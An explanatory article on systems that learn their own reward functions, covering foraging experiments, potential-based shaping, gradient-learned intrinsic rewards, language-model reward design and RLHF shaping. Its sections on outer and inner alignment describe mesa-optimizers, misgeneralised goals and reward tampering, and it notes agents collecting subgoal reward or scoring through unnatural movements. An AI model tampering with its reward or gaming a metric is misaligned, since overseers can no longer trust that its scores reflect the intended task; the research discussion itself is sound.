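# The outer objective behind systems that learn their own reward functions

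## What does it mean for a system to learn its own reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as high a numerical score as it can. In most applications, a person writes the reward function, the rule that produces the score. In some systems, an automatic process learns the reward function instead. It tries many candidate rules, or adjusts one gradually, and keeps the version under which the program performs best by some other standard. Researchers often compare this to natural selection, which shaped the brain circuits that make food pleasant and injury painful. Each animal then learns from pleasure and pain during its life.

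### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that assigns, for each state, a probability to every action open to the agent. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the return, the reward that accumulates over time. Most work uses a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

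return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward counts for about 90% as much when it arrives ten steps later.

Everything the agent learns therefore depends on the reward function, and a good one can be hard to write. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) recounts how engineers at Sony AI trained an agent to race cars in the game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded it for progress around the track and penalized it for leaving the course or hitting a wall. The agent learned to stay behind a fast opponent, where it could collect its progress reward without risking a collision, so the engineers added a reward for overtaking. A system that learns its own reward function automates the loop these engineers carried out themselves, in which they wrote a reward function, trained an agent on it, judged the result, and revised the function.

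A much smaller example, from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, shows the parts more clearly. An agent forages for food in a simulated six-by-six grid, which barriers with gaps divide into four rooms. Two boxes occupy two of the grid's four corners. They stay there for the agent's whole lifetime, but their positions vary between environments, giving six possible arrangements. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. In the basic version, every closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half open for one time step, and the agent must eat during that step, before the food, imagined as live prey, escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Eating satiates the agent for one step, and it is hungry at all other times.

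Nothing in this world determines what the agent's reward should be. The reward function could encourage eating by giving a high number whenever the agent is satiated. It could also encourage opening boxes by giving a fairly high number whenever a box is half open. Singh and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on hunger and the condition of the two boxes. One could extend their setting with a reward for exploring, such as a small positive number each time the agent visits a new square.

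### Why a value function is not a learned reward

A value function is the agent's prediction of the return it can expect from a state. Suppose the forager is rewarded only for eating. It gets no reward for reaching the square in front of a closed box, but that square has a high value because a meal is two steps away. Agents act largely on such predictions, which they have to learn. An agent that has learned a value function has learned something about reward, but it has not learned its reward function, although the two are easily confused.

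The forager's learning rule makes the difference plain. It uses a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value, Q(s, a), for each pairing of a state s with an action a. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

The number α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, s′ is the state the agent reaches, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The rule takes the reward r on the right-hand side as given and changes only Q, so the reward for opening a box is the same after a million steps of learning as it was at the start. For the agent to learn the reward, something outside this rule has to change r.

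Psychologists make a similar distinction between primary rewards, such as food, and secondary rewards, which an animal comes to value because they predict primary ones. Singh and colleagues compare reward functions to primary rewards and value functions to secondary rewards. A secondary reward stops motivating an animal if the primary reward no longer follows it, which suggests a test. If the food disappeared from every box, a forager rewarded only for eating would gradually stop valuing opening boxes, because the meals it predicted would not come. A forager rewarded for opening boxes would keep opening them.

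Researchers' terminology does not always separate the reward function from the learned value function. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives "learned reward model" as another name for the learned value function, while in work on human feedback a reward model supplies r. A reliable way to tell the two apart is to check which quantity the agent's learning updates change and which they take as input.

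### Two nested loops

A system that learns its own reward function runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns from the current reward function. The outer loop changes the reward function and compares the results.

For the forager, the inner loop is one lifetime, which lasts 10,000 time steps in the basic version. The agent starts in one of the six arrangements with an almost blank table of values and learns from whatever reward function it has. The outer loop scores that reward function. Singh and colleagues drew an environment at random, ran a new agent through a whole lifetime and counted the meals it ate, then repeated this many times and took the average. They scored 54,000 candidate reward functions this way and took the highest-scoring one as their approximation to what they call the optimal reward function.

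The count of meals is the outer objective. Singh and colleagues call it fitness, by analogy with an animal's reproductive success. It scores a finished lifetime in order to compare reward functions, whereas a reward applies to a moment and serves to change behaviour. It is also undiscounted, so a late meal counts as much as an early one, whatever γ the agent uses in its own learning. One of the candidate reward functions may well be a direct copy of the outer objective, rewarding meals and nothing else, but the procedure treats it like any other candidate.

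Singh and colleagues expected the two loops to learn different things. In all six arrangements, an agent must open a box before it can eat, so the outer loop can build that into the reward. The boxes' locations change from one environment to the next, so each agent has to learn them for itself.

### From the designer's intent to the agent's goals

With two loops in play, there are four places where one might look for what the system is "for".

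| Layer | What it is | In the foraging example |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intent | What the people building the system want from it, whether or not they have managed to write it down | An agent that can feed itself wherever the boxes stand |
| Outer objective | The criterion by which the outer loop compares candidate reward functions | The number of meals in a lifetime |
| Learned reward | The reward function that the outer loop selected or adjusted, and from which the agent learns | A number for each combination of hunger and box condition |
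| Agent's goals | What the trained agent in fact pursues | Meals, or open boxes, or the corners where boxes have always stood |

Each layer retains rather little of the one before it. The outer objective includes only the part of the designer's intent that the designer manages to express as a score. A designer might also want the agent to leave the boxes undamaged, but a score that counts only meals doesn't include that goal.

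The outer objective ranks the candidate reward functions. Each candidate gets one score, averaged over the selection environments, which are the situations in which the outer loop tests it. Two candidates that lead to the same number of meals in those environments get the same score, even if agents trained on them would behave quite differently in a larger grid or with a third kind of box.

The agent receives the learned reward as one number per step. It does not receive the rule that generates the numbers, and several rules may fit those it has seen. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates this with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects,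 the agent might head for either. The same ambiguity applies to the forager, since its boxes are always in corners.

The fourth layer needs some care because not every trained system has goals in a substantial sense. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but isn't trying to; a person searched for an object that would do that. They reserve the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective represented inside it. Similarly, Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, counts a policy that has learned no goals as neither aligned nor misaligned. The forager, with its table of values, is closer to the bottle cap than to a mesa-optimizer. Saying it pursues open boxes is shorthand for how it behaves, but for a more capable agent the same words could describe something in its internal workings.

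### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers usually divide the problem of matching these layers into two parts. Outer alignment is agreement between the designer's intent and the training objective, and inner alignment is agreement between that objective and the goals of the trained system. Both terms come from Hubinger and colleagues, who had in mind the ordinary case of a single training process with a single objective. In that case, any mismatch between the designer's intent and the system's goals must be a failure of outer alignment, inner alignment, or both.

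A system that learns its reward is trained with two objectives. The outer objective shapes the reward, and the learned reward shapes the agent. This leaves three possible gaps, which lie between the designers' intent and the outer objective, between the outer objective and the learned reward, and between the learned reward and the agent's own goal. The first is usually called an outer alignment problem and the third an inner alignment problem, but there is no settled view on which term covers the second.

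A forager's learned reward function might reward opening boxes because this led to many meals in the selection environments. If the forager is then placed in a world where most boxes are empty and spends its lifetime opening them, it is still doing what its reward function rewards. Byrnes would presumably call this outer misalignment, since he applies the term to a reward function that rewards behaviour contrary to what the programmer intended. He reserves inner misalignment for a gap between the reward function and the learned value function an agent uses to judge its plans. But one can also treat the outer loop as the training process, and the reward function and agent together as its product. The training objective was then the number of meals, which was sound enough, and the fault is within the product, so this is a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues reason this way about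 evolution, treating genetic fitness as the training objective and the objective stored in the human brain as what diverged from it.

Other definitions draw the distinctions differently. Leike, in *What is inner alignment?*, starts from meta-reinforcement learning, where training on many separate problems produces a policy that can itself learn new ones. Such a policy may carry an implicit reward function in its network, and Leike defines inner misalignment as a mismatch between that reward function and the desired one when the policy meets a new problem. His definition concerns the learned reward itself rather than what the agent learns from it, which is Byrnes's concern. *Pop quiz* distinguishes an ideal objective, a design objective and a revealed objective, which is whatever best describes what the system actually does. It defines inner misalignment as a discrepancy between the design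 and revealed objectives, a definition that requires no claim about goals inside the network. One of Ngo's several framings sorts failures by cause, with outer failures coming mainly from wrong rewards in training and inner failures mainly from the way the policy tends to generalise. He puts reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward signal by interfering with the reward process, in a separate category.

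These are mostly differences of definition, and no experiment will settle them. They still cause confusion in arguments, because someone who shows that a method secures "inner alignment" between one pair of layers may seem to have shown it for another pair. Writers can avoid this by stating which pair they mean.

### How a system comes by its reward

The outer loop can take several forms. In search, as with the forager, it generates many candidate rewards, trains an agent on each and keeps the best reward. A gradient method adjusts the numbers that define the reward function in whatever direction raises the outer objective, often while the agent is still learning. A language model can also write candidate rewards as code, which software then tests by training agents. In self-judgment, a language model grades its own answers, and training uses the grades as reward. Engineers also fit rewards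 to human data, such as expert demonstrations or people's choices between two pieces of behaviour. They judge a reward by how well it accounts for that data, whereas the forager's outer loop selected rewards by how well an agent did after learning from them.

Mathewson doubts that any of this removes people from the process. He grants that evolutionary search might produce rewards without direct human input, but asks where the fitness function and the basic motivators would come from, and he expects humans to remain the judges of whether the resulting behaviour is good. In the forager's case, somebody decided to count meals, but nobody specified that opening boxes is valuable. If the forager's learned reward function rewards opening boxes, the outer loop discovered that. If an outer process picked every learned reward by some such criterion, in what sense does the system discover its own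 goals, and does the person who sets the criterion control them?

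## Why does optimizing an outer objective produce a different reward?

The outer objective can itself serve as the reward, but a good measure of success is often a poor guide for a learner that does not yet know how to succeed. Singh and colleagues express this through a definition. The optimal reward function is the one from which a given agent learns to achieve the highest average fitness:

Score(r) = 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

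r∗ = arg max Score(r), over all r in R

| Symbol | Meaning | In the boxes experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent: its learning rule, its settings and everything else about it except the reward function | A Q-learner with a table of values |
| R | The set of reward functions the search may choose from | 54,000 ways of assigning numbers to hunger and box condition |
| r, A(r) | One reward function from R, and the agent when it learns from r | One such assignment, and a forager using it |
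| P, E | A probability distribution over environments, and one environment drawn from it | Six equally likely arrangements of the boxes, and one of them |
| h | The history of one lifetime, meaning everything A(r) observes and does in E | 10,000 steps of moving, opening and eating |
| F | The fitness function, which turns a history into a single number | The number of meals |
| 𝔼 | The average over both sources of chance: which environment comes up, and what happens in it | The mean over many simulated lifetimes |
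| arg max | The r that gives the highest score | The winner of the search |

The formula doesn't require r∗ to resemble F. The formula includes the agent A, so changing the agent's memory or learning rule may change which reward is optimal, even if the environments and the outer objective stay the same.

One member of R needs its own symbol. The fitness-based reward, r_F, pays out fitness as the agent gains it, so that the total reward over a lifetime equals F(h). Singh and colleagues require R to contain r_F, and it follows that the optimal reward never scores lower:

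1. r_F is a member of R.
2. r∗ has the highest score of any member of R, so Score(r∗) ≥ Score(r_F).

The proof is short because it uses only the fact that a maximum is at least as large as every value in the set. The guarantee applies only to averages for this agent in these environments, and the two scores may be equal.

### Why the best reward pays for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues searched the 54,000 reward functions for the boxes world under two conditions. In the constant condition, which is the basic version, every closed box contains food. In the step condition, a lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. This crudely models a childhood in which an animal can play but gains nothing from it yet. For each reward function, they took the best result over a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates, so that a poor choice of settings could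 not put the fitness-based reward at a disadvantage.

In both conditions, averaged over 200 sampled environments, the best reward function produced more meals than the best fitness-based one. These are the numbers each of them assigns:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
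| Satiated, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half open and one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half open, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. In the step condition, it gives the agent −0.01 in that state and −0.05 in every other hungry state. The smaller penalty still works as an incentive because the learner compares its options.

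The incentive matters most before any food appears. Under the fitness-based reward, the agent is hungry for the first 10,000 steps, half its life, and receives −0.01 at each one whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Under the best reward, it spends those steps learning where the boxes are and how to get to them. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the agent with the best reward gains meals at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards. The agent with the fitness-based reward starts slowly and speeds up, because it has only then begun to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

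The best reward also changes how the agent feeds. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent gets more meals by going back and forth than by waiting. Agents with the best reward learn to do this, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly wait near one box until it closes.

The exact numbers in the fitness-based reward affect how well the agent does. The best version gives hunger a slightly negative reward instead of zero. Because the agent's value table starts near zero, any action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it explores. A version that gives hunger exactly zero does much worse, although it ranks hunger and satiation in the same order.

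Rewarding a step on the way to food can also go too far. Under some of the 54,000 reward functions, agents kept both boxes open more often than under the winning one but did not take the time to eat. An experiment with food and water in the 2009 paper shows how narrow the useful range can be. The agent gains fitness only while it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst, but when the penalty was too large, agents drank enough and ate too little. Fitness was highest when thirst lowered the reward for a hungry state by only 0.04.

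### A forager that cannot see its food

Given enough time, the boxes agent could have learned to feed well from the fitness-based reward alone. In Singh and colleagues' other experiment, more time would not have helped.

The world is a three-by-three grid in which walls separate the rows into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent can see a worm only when both are on the same square.

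This agent plans using a model of the world, which it builds from how often each action in each state has led to each outcome. It then works out the best course of action according to that model. The state is only the agent's current observation, which consists of its location, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm on its square, so the agent has no record of which corridors it has just searched.

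The search considered rewards of the form

r = β₁ · (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is 0 for an action the agent took there one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.95 after twenty, so a positive β₂ rewards the agent for doing what it has not done recently. Setting β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0 gives the fitness-based reward.

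*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the same weights over runs of 200,000 steps and added an agent that remembers where it has looked since its last meal and plans accordingly.

| Agent | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on actions not taken recently (β₂) | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 1 | 0 | 1.086 | 0.0000086 |
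| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.51 | 0.0060 |
| Best reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 | 0.0745 |
| Remembers where it has looked | none | none | not tested | 0.1153 |

The agent with the fitness-based reward eats about one worm in its life and does far worse than an agent that moves at random. Singh and colleagues explain that its model "hallucinates" food in places where it has found food before. Before the agent's first meal, the model predicts no reward anywhere, so all actions tie and the agent moves at random until it finds a worm. After that, the model predicts some probability of finding food on the same square again. Each empty visit lowers the probability but never brings it to zero. The model also predicts that an untried action will change nothing, so the agent sees no benefit in trying one. It therefore keeps returning to the square where it last ate, while the new worm is always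 somewhere else and stays there until the agent eats it.

The best reward does not correct the model's false predictions. But its second term gives the agent very little for returning to the same square soon, and close to the full 0.989 for each action in a corridor it has not visited for some time. The agent therefore keeps sweeping the corridors systematically and never stops. This forager has to explore all its life because the worm keeps moving, whereas in many applications designers want an agent to explore early and then settle down. The small weight on eating is still necessary, because without it the agent would eat only because it had not tried eating lately.

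The weight on novelty is more than six times the weight on eating, so someone who saw only these two weights would be unlikely to guess that the outer objective counts only worms.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

The fitness-based reward defines success correctly in both experiments. Singh and colleagues note that, with unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a learning rule that is sure to converge, an agent with a simple fitness-based reward would learn the policy that maximizes fitness. The agents in the boxes experiment don't live that long. The worm-eating agent can't see its food and plans with a model that can't represent where the food might be. In both cases the optimal reward function also rewards intermediate steps, such as opening a box or trying a neglected corridor, because the agent can't work out in time that these lead to food.

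Sorg and colleagues tested this explanation directly by varying one of the agent's limitations, how many steps ahead it could plan, while keeping the task the same. They used the corridor world again, but let the agent see the worm. From the least favourable position, reaching the food requires looking eight steps ahead. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

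At depth 0 the agent does not plan and acts randomly, so no reward can help it. At depth 8 and above, the fitness-based reward is already optimal, so the searched reward brings no gain. Between these depths the searched reward helps greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Only the agent's limitation changed, so this experiment is better evidence for the explanation than the two earlier ones. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. If so, the gap between outer objective and optimal reward should narrow as agents become more capable, though their experiment shows this for only one kind of limit in one very small world.

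The same benefit appeared when the agent had other limits. In one grid, the agent's location sensor cannot tell apart the two squares of a dark room. An agent that learns from the designer's objective keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward has a large negative weight, −0.963, on places where the model has been making errors, so the agent takes the longer route around the room. It eats 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138, close to the 0.0903 of the best comparison agent. The same reward weights also did well in a second grid with a different obstacle, which is limited early evidence that a reward found by search may transfer.

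How much can a reward compensate for? In principle, a planning agent's reward can cancel out any error in its model, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove. Suppose the agent plans with a wrong model T, and C(o, a) is whatever ranking of actions a would produce good behaviour after each observation o. Define the reward as

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′|o, a) max C(o′, b)

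where the sum is over the possible next observations o′ and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The reward subtracts exactly what the faulty planning will add back, so the agent ends up acting on C. But this requires a separate number for every combination of observation and action, and somebody or something has to find C first. At that point the reward function already contains the whole policy and the planning contributes nothing.

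These results go against familiar advice. Singh and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, which tells designers to use the reward to communicate what a robot should achieve, not how to achieve it. They still think the advice is sound for people who write rewards by hand, since an agent rewarded for reaching a subgoal may learn to collect that reward and never reach the goal. But they claim that rewards containing useful knowledge of the "how" exist, and that an extensive search can find them.

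However, the search relied on features that people had chosen. Sorg and colleagues say they chose the features in their rewards because they expected them to counter each agent's particular weakness. In the worm experiment, the idea of rewarding actions not taken recently came from people, and the search found only the weights, 0.147 and 0.989. The search could not have found a reward for novelty if nobody had put one into R.

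A separate reward is useful under fairly common conditions. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites earlier work that searched for rewards by genetic programming, an evolutionary method, and named three promising settings, which were a range of different environments, environments that change over time, and short lifetimes. Rewards for means to a goal also appear when language models are trained to reason, although there people write them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the reward for a correct answer as extrinsic, because correctness is the goal, and the rewards for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags as intrinsic, because they aid learning. Only the correctness reward is needed to define the best policy, but the formatting rewards help the model produce answers that the automatic checker can read.

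### How potential-based shaping differs

There is a well-known way to add guidance to a reward without changing what the agent should ultimately do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed it under the name of potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential:

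extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a lifetime that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras almost all cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The remainder depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

With potential-based shaping, if the potential rises when a box opens, the agent gains reward at that moment and loses it again when the box closes. The searched reward in the boxes experiment has no such deduction, so an agent can keep gaining reward from opening boxes indefinitely. The agent may therefore go on collecting reward for a means that no longer serves the end. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in hand-written rewards to extra rewards that do not have the potential-based form.

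*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) summarizes the result more strongly, stating that only this kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics.

Singh and colleagues give two reasons why shaping could not have replaced the rewards they found. The first is that the effect of shaping fades. Adding a shaping reward to a Q-learner is equivalent to starting it with different values in its table, which experience gradually overwrites. In the step condition, a shaping reward for handling boxes would help only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food.

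The other reason applies to the forager that cannot see worms. According to its own model, the best policy is to keep going back to an empty square. Shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, including those in a faulty model, so the agent would still be stuck. Only rewards that change which policy it considers best can free it.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Scoring 54,000 rewards one at a time is practical in a six-by-six grid but infeasible when the reward function is a neural network with many thousands of parameters. Sorg and colleagues developed a gradient method that improves the reward during a single lifetime, but it applied to agents that plan with a given model and learn only the reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to an agent that learns its policy at the same time.

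The system has two sets of adjustable numbers. The policy parameters, θ, determine how likely the agent is to take each action. The reward parameters, η, determine the learned reward. The outer objective is the extrinsic reward supplied by the task, such as the change in a game's score.

1. **Act.** The agent plays with its current policy and stores the states, actions and extrinsic rewards.

2. **Update the policy.** For an action a that the agent took in state s, the policy parameters change to θ′ = θ + αG ∇log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which θ must move to make it more likely. G is the discounted reward that followed, counting the extrinsic reward plus λ times the learned reward, and α is a step size. Actions that preceded a lot of reward become more likely.

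3. **Measure the updated policy.** The question is now how much extrinsic return the policy with parameters θ′ obtains. Call this J. The learned reward does not count towards it. Strictly, the agent should play again with the new policy to find out. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the stored episode and correct for the fact that the old policy produced it, a technique called importance sampling.

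4. **Differentiate back through the update.** The learned reward has no direct effect on J. It affects the policy update, and the updated policy affects J, so the chain rule of calculus gives dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη). The factor dJ/dθ′ measures how a small change in the updated policy would alter the extrinsic return. The factor dθ′/dη measures how differently the policy would have moved in step 2 if the learned reward had been slightly different. It is computable because the learned reward appears in the formula for θ′, as part of G.

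5. **Update the reward.** The reward parameters move a small step in the direction of dJ/dη, and the next round begins with the new policy and the new reward.

Suppose a task has a single decision, in which action X gives 1 point of extrinsic reward and action Y gives none. The learned rewards for the two actions, r(X) and r(Y), both start at 0. The agent chooses X with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so it picks each action half the time. The policy learns only from the learned reward, with α = 1, and we use the average update instead of a single sampled one. In the first round the policy does not change, because both learned rewards are 0. But if r(X) had been slightly higher, the updated parameter θ′ would have risen by 0.25 for each unit of the increase, and each unit of θ′ would have added 0.25 to the extrinsic return. So dJ/dr(X) is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and by the same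 reasoning dJ/dr(Y) is −0.0625. The outer step therefore raises r(X) and lowers r(Y), and from the next round on the policy moves towards X, although its own update never includes the extrinsic reward.

Later methods keep this structure but change parts of it. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the learned reward to reduce the angle between the direction in which it would push the policy and the direction in which the extrinsic reward would push it. This avoids computing the extrinsic gradient at the updated policy. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) differentiates through the policy update to tune a coefficient in that update, not a reward, and uses separate batches of data for the inner and outer steps. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*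 (2026) trains exploratory policies on intrinsic rewards that the outer objective does not change, then passes the extrinsic gradient back through those policies to improve a base policy.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 15 Atari video games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agent with a learned reward beat the same agent without one on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on nine. They tried several settings of the method's extra parameters and plotted the best results, but ran the comparison agent on its default settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The learned reward also beat a simple bonus for staying alive on 13 games, which is evidence against the idea that any steady extra reward would have done as well.

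Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on five simulated walking and running bodies, without tuning it separately for each one. The bodies received their extrinsic reward in lumps every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward improved performance on four bodies and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged body called Ant. Policies trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as those trained on a mixture of both rewards on three bodies, better on one and worse on one. The learned reward had evidently captured enough of the outer objective for an agent to learn to move without receiving the extrinsic reward directly.

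A reward that a network learns in this way need not have the potential-based form, so it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the 2018 method with others that optimize a reward in nested loops. It notes that a closely related method, which learns how heavily to weight a given shaping reward, has no theorem guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same.

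In the main version of the algorithm, the outer objective is part of the reward that updates the policy, and it is the only signal used to update the learned reward. In the version that trains the policy on the learned reward alone, the outer objective is used only to update that reward, through dJ/dη. The agent therefore learns from a reward shaped by earlier measurements of the outer objective, and not from the objective directly.

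No step in either version changes the outer objective. The algorithm adjusts θ and η, while the game's score stays as the programmers wrote it. The outer objective is also fixed in the rest of this family of methods, which *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026) describes as tuning the internal reward "under a fixed external objective".

The outer objective also covers a much shorter span of time here than in the search over complete lifetimes, because the derivative in the 2018 method captures only the effect of one policy update. In the step condition of the boxes experiment, a search over whole lifetimes can find that opening empty boxes helps the agent 10,000 steps later. The gradient method works within a single lifetime, and the agent would get no meals in the first 10,000 steps. The extrinsic return would therefore be zero whatever the agent did,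 so dJ/dη would also be zero and the learned reward would not change until the first meal.

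## Do language models that write or judge their own rewards still answer to a fixed criterion?

The searches in the foraging experiments could only choose among kinds of reward that people had thought of in advance. Language models loosen that restriction because they can write a reward function as code, draft a marking scheme for an open-ended question, or grade their own answers. The more of this work a model does, the harder it is to identify a fixed criterion like the forager's count of meals.

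### Reward functions written as code

Work of this kind goes back largely to *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model reads a description of a control task and writes candidate reward functions for it. For a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible, the model rewarded forward speed, subtracted an amount for energy use, and replaced the whole reward with a penalty when the body was no longer upright. Software then trains a policy on each candidate reward and scores how well the policy does the task. Eureka keeps the best candidate from each batch and has the model write improved versions of it (Li, Tan and Wang, *Beyond Scripted Search*, 2026).

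They define the aim of such a search as Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward, but with a task metric, such as the success rate, in place of fitness. The language model has changed how the search finds candidates but not how it ranks them, and the search doesn't alter the metric or the algorithm that trains the policies.

Li and colleagues' own system, ARBO, gives the model more freedom than earlier methods, in which a fixed rule decides which past candidates go into the prompt for the next one. In one run of 128 candidates under such a rule, 79% never appeared in a later prompt. ARBO's model is an agent with a command line and file tools, so it can read every earlier candidate, along with its score, training curves and any error messages. It also keeps notes on what may have gone wrong.

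The agent does not have this freedom over scoring. A separate program, which Li and colleagues call the oracle, trains a policy on each candidate and records the result. The agent cannot run the oracle or revise its records, and it can read the task's code but not edit it. The model's weights do not change during the process, and a fixed rule determines when it refines the best candidate and when it starts afresh. The task description includes the metric, so the agent can try to score well on it but cannot change it.

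On ten simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands, the best rewards that ARBO found gave an average success rate of 0.918, against 0.792 for Eureka. Policies that learned from the success signal alone averaged 0.014, so this outer objective was almost useless as a reward, although it was good enough to choose between rewards. The figures for ARBO and Eureka are each search's best scores on the metric it used to rank candidates. This makes the comparison between them fair, but the scores themselves are probably somewhat too high.

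The search also cannot detect anything that the metric leaves out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may score well through unnatural movements, which a written history of scores does not reveal. In one experiment with Eureka, a person supplied the feedback instead. After seeing the result for the humanoid, the person asked for a new reward function that would make the behaviour resemble forward running. The criterion was that person's judgement, which could change between rounds because no code fixed it.

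ARBO's language model writes rewards but learns from the outcome only through its notes. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the model that writes the rewards. This proposer model writes reward functions, policies train on them, and the policies' performance on a set of validation tasks becomes the proposer's reward. Average performance rose over the outer steps on household tasks in a text-based simulator and on two collections of maths problems. It also rose on separate test tasks, which is evidence that the proposer did not simply fit the validation set. The system learns at three levels, the proposer, the reward and the policy, and the validation score is the outer objective for all three.

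### Rewards fitted to human choices

No program can compute a success rate for most of what people ask of a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences instead. People compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model to their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version. Engineers normally freeze the reward model before training the language model on its scores.

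Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned correction to the frozen reward model. The total reward is the reward model's score plus 0.3 times the output of a small network, the shaping function. Chu describes two loops. The inner loop does RLHF on individual tasks, and the outer loop tunes the shaping function across 64 of them. The main part of the outer loss, which the outer loop tries to make small, is

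loss = −log [ exp R(preferred) / (exp R(preferred) + exp R(rejected)) ]

where R is the total reward for an answer. If the preferred and the rejected answer get the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the preferred answer gets one point more, and to 0.13 if it gets two. Of the two smaller terms in the loss, one spreads the rewards out and the other holds the shaping function near the potential-based form. The outer objective is therefore mostly agreement with recorded preferences.

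Chu's algorithm, as printed, does not quite match this description. It adjusts the shaping function on stored pairs of answers, freezes it, and only then trains a policy with reinforcement learning. Unlike the forager's outer loop, it never scores a reward by what an agent achieves after learning from it, so it has more in common with fitting a second reward model.

Chu's further claim that the correction leaves the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping should, seems doubtful. In the sum where the shaping terms cancelled, the final state's potential dropped out because discounting shrinks it towards zero over a long lifetime. But a language model's answer is short, so this potential remains, and the final state is the finished answer, which the policy chooses. If two finished answers have different potentials, the correction can reverse their order. Such a reversal even lowers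 the loss wherever the frozen reward model disagrees with the recorded preference.

The correction raised the win rate from 84.3% to 90.8% on a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. Chu tried it on one base model with 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how general the gain is.

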